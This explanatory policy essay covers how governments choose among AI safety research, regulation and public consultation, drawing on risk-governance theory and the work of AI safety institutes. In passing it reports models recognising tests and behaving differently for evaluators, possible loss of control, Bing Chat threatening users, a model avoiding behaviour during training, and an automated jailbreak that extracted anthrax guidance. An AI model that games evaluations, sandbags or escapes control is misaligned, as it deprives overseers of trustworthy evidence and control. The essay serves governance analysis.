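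The committee therefore proposed an "analytic-deliberative process", in which affected people help frame the questions, experts analyse them, and the results go back for discussion, as many times as necessary. It argued that citizens have a right to take part in public decisions, sometimes know things that experts don't, and may be more willing to trust the outcome if they take part.

A dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, supports the second reason. Officials ran test burns to reduce uncertainty about the risk, and the controversy grew. Some residents feared that by the time the tests were over, the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the results. Emissions data would not have revealed that problem. The same concern applies when a company sends an AI model for testing shortly before launch, after it has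 paid for the training.

The process can also help a government that has to act before it has enough evidence. In 1992 and 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated limits on disinfectant by-products in drinking water with the groups the rule would affect. The negotiators found that they knew too little about untreated water to set a limit with confidence. They proposed a provisional limit and a second rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing information, and planned to reconsider the limit in a few years.

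All this takes time and money, and the committee acknowledged in a later chapter of *Understanding Risk* that concerns about practicality were legitimate. It recommended extensive deliberation for a small number of novel or disputed decisions and standard procedures for routine ones, which still requires someone to decide which are routine.

### Matching the risk to the people

In 2005, a team led by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn produced a framework that classifies risks by what people know about them and how far they agree. Under this scheme, more people should take part when a risk is more difficult. The International Risk Governance Council, a non-profit organisation, describes the scheme in its introduction to the framework (IRGC, 2017).

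| Type of risk | What makes it difficult | IRGC's example | An AI problem of this type | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little, since the benefits of acting are clear | Car accidents, where seat belts help | Known child abuse images in training data | Officials |
| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and measure | Disruption of a large electricity grid | One widely used model failing at many companies at once | Officials and outside experts |
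| Uncertain | Data are missing or poor | Releasing new organisms before a complete assessment | An AI agent escaping its operators' control | Officials, outside experts, industry and directly affected groups |
| Ambiguous | People interpret the risk differently or hold different values | Genetically modified crops | Companies monitoring private conversations for signs of illness | Officials, outside experts, industry, affected groups and the general public |

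The logic is that each difficulty calls for a different response. With more expertise, people can understand a complicated system. When data are missing, experts have less to offer, and the people who would be harmed by a mistake should have a say in how cautious to be. When people disagree about values, there is no good reason to limit the discussion to those with a direct stake.

IRGC cites North Sea herring as a success. Regulators ignored early signs of low stocks, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When stocks fell again in 1995, regulators combined the science with an assessment of fishermen's and the industry's concerns, and involved them in the decision to restore quotas. The fishery had recovered by 2003. But regulators had also learned from the first collapse, so it is hard to know how much the fishermen's involvement contributed.

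The scheme is useful, but it works better for questions than for whole risks. IRGC says that most risks combine several types. The chatbot that agrees with its users raises an uncertain question about causes and an ambiguous one about privacy, and the same people needn't answer both. Loss of control is also hard to classify, because if the whole population would suffer, everybody belongs to an affected group and the last two rows no longer differ.

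The classification also gives power to whoever makes it. A company that prefers not to deal with the public has an incentive to describe its product as merely complex. It would help to involve stakeholders from the start, when people are still defining the problem, as IRGC recommends. But IRGC also warns that an overly inclusive process can end without a decision.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

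All these schemes rely to some extent on assessors being able to describe a risk without deciding how much it matters. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that they often can't. Inductive risk, a term she took from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends partly on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

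Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is "safe enough", because they may differ on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose tests leave a probability *q* that a new model is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model would do harm *L*, and holding back a safe one would lose benefits worth *D*. Delay has the lower expected loss when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, or when *q* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should wait only if the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a wrongful release is 99 times worse, the company should wait whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

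The choice of a confidence level is similar. Weinberg's experiment would need 8 billion mice at 95% confidence but only 195 million at 60%, and no fact about mice determines which level is right. The National Academies committee noted in 1996 that standard statistical tests also start from the assumption that an activity is harmless, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it.

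Douglas's most persuasive example is a set of microscope slides of female rats' livers, in which three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. The slides came from a study of rats dosed with dioxin, which researchers at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the slides again in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. In the 1990 evaluation, seven experts disagreed so often that they voted, and called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its rules after that count.

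A pathologist who calls every doubtful liver growth harmless will tend to understate the danger to the public, while calling them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, and Douglas supports doing this where it works. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats.

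The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin had already replied to earlier versions of this argument. They held that scientists need not weigh the consequences of error, because the people who use the science can do that. A scientist can report that a chemical has a 10% chance of being harmful and leave the minister to decide whether 10% is too much. Brian MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, added that the argument from inductive risk relies on a poor model of how scientists reason, in which they accept or reject one hypothesis at a time. He wanted officials to deal with values openly in a structured analysis of the decision, so that assessors would not slip them informally into the assessment.

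Douglas answered that scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes because people treat what they say as authoritative. Douglas also argued that scientists make many choices that never reach a minister, such as how to classify several hundred ambiguous slides.

The defenders are right about the 3/*n* rule, because a laboratory can publish the number of trials and failures, and anyone can then calculate the bound at whatever confidence they prefer. But much AI testing is more like the slides, and Douglas is right about those. For example, the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

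Testers can leave more of the decision about what counts as harmful to regulators than they usually do. Suppose graders find 20 clearly harmful replies in 1,000 and another 60 that are doubtful. If the testers report a failure rate of 2%, they have decided that the doubtful replies don't count, without saying so. If they report a range of 2% to 8%, a regulator can see how much depends on that decision. Reporting a range deals with the judgements that testers know they are making, but probably not with all the ones they make without noticing.

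### Where these ideas appear in AI policy

The 1983 distinction between risk assessment and risk management is the easiest to recognise. The international AI safety report does only risk assessment, since it assesses evidence and leaves recommendations to others. Many governments have given the testing of advanced AI to institutes that do not regulate it, which is more separation than the 1983 committee advised. They should expect the drawback the committee predicted, that regulators may not get the answers they need when they need them.

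The "evidence dilemma" in the international report is another name for inductive risk. It is a choice between two kinds of error, acting too early and acting too late. OpenAI faced the same choice on a smaller scale when it accepted some false alarms to detect more users in distress.

Renn's scheme has a less obvious counterpart. China's framework and the European Union's AI Act both grade risks largely by how serious they are. Those grades don't show who should help write a rule, because a risk's seriousness doesn't determine how simple it is or how much it divides a country.

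The 1996 revision is the least evident in the agendas described earlier. Experts wrote the Singapore agenda without most of the people it affects, and they acknowledge this. Women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes would probably have proposed different criteria from the AI Security Institute's.

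## The tests governments use to choose between research, rules and consultation

Governments seldom publish a procedure for deciding whether an AI safety problem needs more research, a new rule or a public debate, but they do give reasons for particular decisions. Seven tests recur in their policy papers and the expert reports they commission: how mature the science is, how severe the harm is, how fast it spreads, how well existing law covers the problem, how much people disagree about values, how far the state's authority over the companies concerned extends, and how much a measure would slow economic growth.

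The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, from February 2024, combines several of these. Ministers would consider binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate and targeted measures were available;
- they weren't confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures;
- existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks;
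- they were confident that new rules would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Each of the four conditions is reasonable, but together they make inaction the default, because failing any one is enough to stop a law. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). In practice the conditions overlap, so the chance of meeting all four is probably higher.

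### Seven tests and where they mislead

**Maturity of the science.** The British government expected every country to legislate eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". But people can understand a harm well before they know how to fix it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, lists bias, scams and sexual images made without consent among the risks with clear evidence of harm. It lists hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control among those with growing but unclear evidence. Developers have only partly learned to remove bias, despite the clear evidence that it does harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that training can fairly easily stop a model from insulting a demographic group, while subtler associations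 persist. A regulator who tested only for insults would wrongly conclude that the model was no longer biased.

**Severity and reversibility.** If nobody can undo a harm, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. Casper and Mindermann give downloadable models their own policy area partly because the risks spread irreversibly after release. But a government that ranks problems by the worst imaginable outcome may neglect smaller harms to many people. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues offer a useful check, marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. This check can also mislead if governments treat missing measurements as a reason to do nothing. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for keeping existing regulation until people understand the marginal risks.

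**Speed of spread and time left to intervene.** A harm that spreads quickly leaves less time for study. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) use this test in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. They cite a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. They warn that the monitor collects media reports, so its growth doesn't measure growth in actual harm. Journalists are much more likely to report a fake video of a presidential candidate than a job application that software rejected unfairly.

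**Coverage by existing law.** If a law already covers the harm, a new one may only add confusion. But a law can apply without anyone enforcing it. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* describes a 2023 analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which found that no British regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment. A law can also put the duty on the wrong company. In a fictional example from the government, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified candidate, and an investigation finds that the foreign model behind it was trained on biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the company least able to fix the model.

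Renn's scheme would involve the general public when people disagree about values, but governments do so less consistently. The British paper acknowledges a conflict over whether companies should release powerful models openly, since openness helps science and accountability but can increase risk. On that question, the government chose to work closely with "the open source community and AI developers", who know the subject but have a stake in it. It promised to involve the wider public in its policy more generally.

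Governments can also easily mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. The California report cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% felt optimistic or excited. Those groups may have different values, or they may just expect different things to happen. A citizens' panel is better suited to a disagreement about values than to one about facts.

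One test is reach, because a rule works only on companies that a regulator can find and compel. The British government admitted that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against developers of the most powerful models. This test can lead officials to regulate the companies closest to hand, such as an employer in Leeds, when a developer in California has more control over the problem. Voluntary agreements can extend a government's reach, but they are unreliable. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that MPs were worried by claims that Britain's AI safety institute had been unable to test some unreleased models, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit.

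**Effect on growth and competitiveness.** In a House of Lords debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), one speaker wanted innovation and competition to be the "guiding focus" of any AI legislation, but supported some safety requirements for the riskiest models. The cost of complying with a rule is usually easier to see than its economic benefits. Casper and Mindermann describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. In the British government's recruitment example, unclear liability discourages companies from using AI, so a rule that settled who pays might increase adoption.

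### Two explicit schemes

Qiao and colleagues combine several of these tests in a grid. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people a harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

| | Localised consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
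| **Higher urgency** | Rapid response: share incident reports, coordinate platforms, warn and help those affected | Safeguards before deployment: test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone release if necessary, prepare to take over or roll back |
| **Lower urgency** | Routine management: check quality, use human review and user feedback | Long-term monitoring: track effects on different groups, then adjust training, teaching and support for people changing jobs |

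The grid is useful because two serious problems can need different responses. Platforms need to share warnings about a wave of voice-cloning scams within a week, whereas a gradual change in what pupils learn has to be measured over years. Qiao and colleagues expect problems to move around the grid as capabilities spread and safeguards improve, so they recommend reassessing them regularly.

The two dimensions do not include evidence, so a government can prepare for a danger before it is well understood. Qiao and colleagues call for particular emphasis on pre-deployment safeguards for advances that could lead to superintelligence, although they acknowledge uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is and what conditions would trigger it.

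The tests set no numerical thresholds, and the factors that determine urgency can conflict. Loss of control has caused little documented harm, but people might have very little time to stop it, so two competent officials could put it in different rows of the grid. The grid also has no cell for asking the public what it would accept. Even the rapid response depends on incident reporting, which is weak in most of the 24 countries the same report assesses.

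Governments can also use long-term monitoring as an excuse for delay. Qiao and colleagues cite Bank of Korea research which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of AI, and a government that waited until they could might offer retraining several years too late.

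In the Singapore Consensus, by contrast, Casper and Mindermann identify what is holding progress back in some policy areas. In child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and see adoption as the main obstacle. For loss of control, the science itself is an obstacle, because researchers still need evaluations that work on models that can detect when they are being tested. For mental health, they want trials in real use, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine.

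Knowing what limits progress on a problem is often more helpful than knowing how serious the problem is. Child abuse images and loss of control are both serious, but an enforcement team would achieve more on child abuse images, while another research grant would probably achieve more on loss of control.

However, a minister who read only the word "mature" might cut the work that people harmed by downloadable models most need. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to remove a model's ability to turn photographs of people into fake nude images so that nobody can restore it. Casper and Mindermann list finding one as a research priority.

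### How much evidence should come before rules

The "evidence dilemma" is the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The 2025 edition of the international AI safety report warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make a late response impossible. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Waiting may therefore give a government more test results that it has less reason to trust.

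The best argument for delaying rules is that governments find it hard to fix a bad one. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Over the following months, developers made large gains by giving models more computing power while they answered questions, as well as during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that a model with a given level of performance could be trained with less computing power. A rule based only on the computing power used in training would already have begun to miss some capable models.

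Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue for restraint on different grounds. They say there is no past data for calibrating the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI, so policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. A clean safety record can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the disaster on its tenth, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

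The law can make matters worse by giving companies a reason not to document risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies how an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help an opponent in court. If companies have no duty to document risks, a government that waits for evidence would be relying on people whose lawyers have advised them not to create it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but say it strengthens the case for a process rule, which can produce the missing information.

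They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly, and the United Kingdom had adopted one, its AI institute.

The argument is convincing for problems that officials don't understand, but it has limits. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That is more plausible for OpenAI than for a small company, although thresholds based on cost or computing power would spare most small companies. They also acknowledge that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later, but reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Process rules also do little for people already hurt by a well-understood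 harm, such as victims of fake nudes, because a better national register of models wouldn't remove the images.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar position, although Bommasani and sixteen co-authors had argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers made highly committal policy. The 2025 article adds that policy should help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to gather it faster. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about the 2025 article, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

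Fields differ over what counts as evidence. Health officials may want a randomised trial, while economic officials often act on forecasts. The California report accepts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. The example is persuasive because physicists understand nuclear weapons very well. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so a simulation of loss of control deserves some weight, but much less than a calculation of blast damage.

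Most people in this debate could therefore support rules on disclosure, incident reporting and access for outside testers. They still disagree about how much evidence should justify banning or delaying a product, and more reporting won't settle that unless someone decides in advance what the reports would have to show.

### MPs ask what would trigger a law

In December 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that every government would have to legislate on AI eventually, but "we do not want to rush to legislate and get this wrong". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked ministers to state the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, including any measures of model performance or computing power. The MPs also wanted the next government to report to Parliament every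 quarter on whether AI had met those criteria.

The request was modest. Ministers could have chosen not to legislate after AI met their criteria, but they would have had to explain why.

After a general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's answer on 10 January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that ministers intended to legislate for developers of the most powerful models and would consult on their proposals. *Governance of AI*, a summary from another law firm, Wiggin, describes "highly targeted" requirements for a "handful of companies". Neither summary mentions trigger criteria or quarterly reviews.

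The new government went further than its predecessor by promising a law, but it did not give MPs what they had asked for. The promise had no date or trigger, which made it harder to check than a list of conditions.

### Three problems run through the tests

The seven tests can favour different responses to the same problem, as with sexual deepfakes, AI models that recognise when they are being tested, and AI in hiring. The entries below are judgements, and some would differ between countries.

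| Test | Sexual deepfakes | Models that recognise tests | AI in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of the science | Harm well documented; removable safeguards unsolved | Low; reliable evaluations still a research priority | Bias well documented; subtle bias hard to remove |
| Severity and reversibility | Severe for victims; copies hard to recall | Little direct harm, but could hide severe dangers | Lost income and opportunity; correctable if someone notices |
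| Speed and time left | Spreads within hours | Little time before each new release | Gradual adoption, but one flaw can affect many employers |
| Existing law | Often covers people who share images, less often toolmakers | Few specific duties | Covers discrimination, but enforcement is patchy |
| Disagreement about values | Low about the harm, higher about restricting open models | Mostly about how much uncertainty to accept | High about what counts as fair |
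| Reach | Good for large platforms, poor for downloaded models | Better, because few companies build frontier models | Good for employers, poor for foreign developers |
| Cost to growth | Low for removing images, higher for restricting open models | Low for research, high if releases must wait | Audits cost money, but clearer liability may help adoption |
| **Likely response** | Rules now, with research on safeguards | Research, plus duties to disclose results and give testers access | Enforcement, clearer liability and consultation on fairness |

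Sexual deepfakes do severe harm, which favours a rule, but the state's limited reach makes a rule less effective. A regulator can order a large platform to remove a picture, but it can't easily stop someone from making another on a home computer. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe these abuses are. This gap matters when setting a police budget, but legislators can decide to ban sexual deepfakes of children without knowing the number of victims.

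The usual response to a severe but uncertain danger is to test the model before release, as the World Internet Conference grid recommends. Testing is less reliable when a model can recognise the test, because the model may behave well for evaluators but differently for customers. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model won't recognise tests, so they couldn't be sure of complying with a law that required it. Funding research is therefore sensible, but ministers must still decide whether companies may release models while the research continues.

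Discrimination law already applies to hiring, which suggests that no new rule is necessary, but under the test of reach, that law may not cover the developer of a hiring tool. People also disagree about what the tool should do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have the experience the employer wants. If the tool shortlists everyone with that experience, it selects men at twice the rate of women. If it shortlists 30 of each, the rates are equal, but it passes over ten experienced men in favor of ten women without the experience.

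An engineer can build either tool and measure it precisely, but can't establish which is fair. If women lacked experience because employers had discriminated against them, many people would favour the second. Researchers may also overlook the distinctions that matter most in a particular country. Casper and colleagues point out that Western discussions of fairness often focus on race and gender, while caste, religion and language matter greatly in India.

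The order in which officials apply the tests can therefore affect their decision. An official who starts with existing law may send the hiring problem to a regulator without applying the other tests. Another who starts with values may hold a consultation first, leaving candidates with little protection while it runs.

### Scandal, lobbying and rivalry

Governments also respond to pressures that they rarely list as tests, such as a recent scandal. Publicity about a teenager's death probably helped California to pass Adam's Law, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the stated tests, because a death is also evidence of severity. Incident counts also mix publicity with evidence of harm, since they often depend on what journalists choose to report.

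There is some evidence of lobbying. After the British government decided in 2024 not to legislate immediately, Computer Weekly quoted one reaction that applauded it for "listening to the CBI and other industry voices". The CBI, or Confederation of British Industry, is a large employers' group. This suggests that business groups had made their case to ministers, who might have made the same decision anyway.

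Expert advice can reflect industry interests too. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose, including a senior post at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't identify the companies. A policymaker would want to know about these affiliations before relying on the article, though they don't refute its argument.

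Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be a tactic, but not that any particular person is using them that way. The California report draws lessons from tobacco as well, but says explicitly that it doesn't assume AI companies have the same motives. Companies sometimes lobby for rules, too, as OpenAI did when it supported Adam's Law.

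Rivalry between states can also be an argument for or against regulation. According to Whittaker, the Commons committee saw American and European policies as attempts to gain a "competitive regulatory advantage", and wanted Britain to establish its own framework quickly. In the Lords debate, the speaker who wanted innovation to guide AI law cited China's rapid progress while arguing for some safety requirements. In the United States, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress argued against SB 1047 on competitiveness grounds.

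Competitiveness is a stated test in Britain, but ministers have not said how much weight it carries. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published three days after the government's answer to the MPs, opened with the prime minister calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A minister can support both that plan and a safety law, but has to choose between their aims when a particular rule threatens to delay a product or send an investment abroad.

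## What governments give to AI safety institutes and research funders

Governments have given AI safety institutes money, staff and introductions to AI companies, but seldom any power over those companies. A minister who has to balance safety against growth will usually find paying for research the easiest of the three routes, because it doesn't delay anyone's product.

### From a question to a finding

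*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes how four experts at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax in May 2026. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of equipment and a recipe.

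Anthrax easily meets the Institute's three criteria for choosing which risks to study. Some of the Institute's roughly 100 employees come from British intelligence agencies, so it probably has better advice than a university laboratory on which details would help an attacker.

Hiring these people is difficult. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the Institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by the time of the article. A government can find a hundred people willing to make such financial sacrifices for a few years, but it would struggle to find thousands.

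The testers also need access to the model, preferably before release and without the limits a company puts on ordinary accounts. Companies don't tell the Institute how they train their best models, so it can show that a safeguard fails but can't look for the cause in earlier stages of training, the way Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy.

The Institute publishes some of its results and shares others only with certain companies and government agencies. Keeping an anthrax recipe secret makes sense, but The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot, so a school choosing between chatbots couldn't use the finding to avoid it.

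After a test, the Institute tells the developer what it found. British law does not require the developer to fix the problems, but "they try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models. His team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

Ministers don't have to act on the findings either, though they sometimes do. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), cited the Institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model a week after the company announced it. The letter warned businesses that AI could now find and exploit software weaknesses, work that used to require rare expertise. In November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*,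 the Danish journalist Kristian Fischer-Nielsen (2026) reported the Institute's warning that a new advance had accelerated AI development and that developers risked losing control.

### Seven institutes compared

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed a few months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations but also included research, standards and cooperation between governments, industry and the public.

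The study also collected criticisms. Some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected subjects such as fairness, or that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Others worried that a close relationship with industry, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial.

Britain's institute is still by far the largest. The table's older figures for Japan, Singapore and Canada come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing by the Brussels think tank CFG. They show what the institutes started with rather than what they spend now.

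| Institute | Parent body | Funding and staff | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, under changes announced in July 2026 | £360 million by May 2026, with another £120 million announced in October; about 100 staff | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | About $10 million for 2026 | None of its own |
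| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No clear figure in 2024 | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government research funds | None; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million to set up the centre in 2022 | None |
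| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million for 2024 to 2029 | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of the national IndiaAI Mission | None |

The British and American sums aren't directly comparable, because the American one covers a single year and the British one appears to cover several. But even if Britain spread its £360 million over ten years, it would spend about $48 million a year, nearly five times as much as the United States.

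An institute's parent department affects which officials it works with. According to the British government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), ministers broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026 and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI. The Institute is now closer to the prime minister. Online safety went to the culture department, so the officials responsible for protecting children from harmful chatbots no longer share a department with the Institute, the government's main AI testing team.

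Moving closer to the prime minister doesn't necessarily make the Institute more accountable to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the Institute's director, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The Institute then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. The MPs wanted its evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. In its research agenda, the Institute still promises mainly measurement on that subject.

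### What changed with the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's *Performance report* attributes the change to a focus on "strengthening protections against the risks AI poses to national security". Ministers said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. People who had criticised the first institutes for neglecting fairness therefore had more reason to complain.

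The Institute kept its work on loss of control after it was renamed, along with separate teams for AI control and alignment. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, told Parliament in a letter about the renamed body that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A good deal of the Institute's research is about systems that could cause harm without a malicious user, though its new name might suggest a focus on hackers and terrorists.

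The United States went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to serve as industry's main contact in government and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and would also examine foreign AI systems for back doors.

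Within a year, the American government had become much more interested in testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated versions of the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Officials made these agreements even though the change of name had suggested they would leave companies alone.

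In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name refers to methods, and governments can agree on how to measure a model even if they disagree about whether to regulate it. Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and India have kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

### Turning alignment into research problems

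The aim "make sure advanced AI doesn't deceive us" is too broad to base a grant proposal on, so the alignment team at the AI Security Institute divides it into smaller problems. The team starts with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers sketch the argument they want to make, look for the steps they can't yet support, and restate each gap as a problem in an existing academic field. The Institute then looks for experts in that field who don't currently work on alignment, and funds them.

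The team began with honesty because many of the ways an AI system could do great harm involve hiding something from people. Its worked example is debate. In a simple version, two AI systems argue about a hard question and a human judges who won. Developers hope honesty will be the winning strategy, because an opponent can point out a lie.

A developer who said this training had produced a trustworthy system would have to defend four claims. For each claim, the table lists a gap and the people who might work on it.

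| Claim | Gap | Who could work on it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI learned to play the debate game well | It may deliberately avoid trying some behaviour in training, so that training can't reinforce it | Learning theorists and machine learning researchers |
| The game rewards correct answers | Some false arguments are too long to refute, and human judges make mistakes | Complexity theorists and cognitive scientists |
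| The AI behaves similarly after release | Real use differs from training | Machine learning researchers |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | One wrong answer can be disastrous in some settings | Safety engineers, together with whoever decides what risk is acceptable |

The problem of long false arguments is an example of this translation. Theorists have found that in some debate games, a dishonest player can quickly (in polynomial time) build an argument that an honest player would need an impractical amount of time (exponential time) to refute. Suppose an argument of *n* steps takes *n*² operations to write and 2ⁿ to refute. A 50-step argument would then take the dishonest player 2,500 operations and the honest player about a quadrillion.

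Put this way, the problem is to work out what kinds of argument a judge with limited time can check, which complexity theorists have studied for decades. It can be stated with hardly any mention of AI, so a professor who knows nothing about chatbots could apply for money to work on it, and a funder could tell whether the resulting proof was correct.

Even a good solution would leave some errors. Learning theory can typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small fraction of failures. If ε is one in a thousand, a system will get about 1,000 of every million answers wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, most will probably do little damage. The team is more worried about an advanced model that can control where it fails, since it could concentrate its 1,000 wrong answers on the questions where people most depend on the answer.

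The fourth claim also raises the trans-scientific question of how many wrong answers people should tolerate from a system that helps run a power grid. The method helps by listing this judgement alongside the mathematics, so a minister can see that someone still has to make it.

The list of gaps depends on the plan the researchers start with, and debate may fail. A commenter on the team's post expected debate to fail but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The commenter also argued that some ideas, such as systematic human error, might be too large to define precisely before anyone starts work on them.

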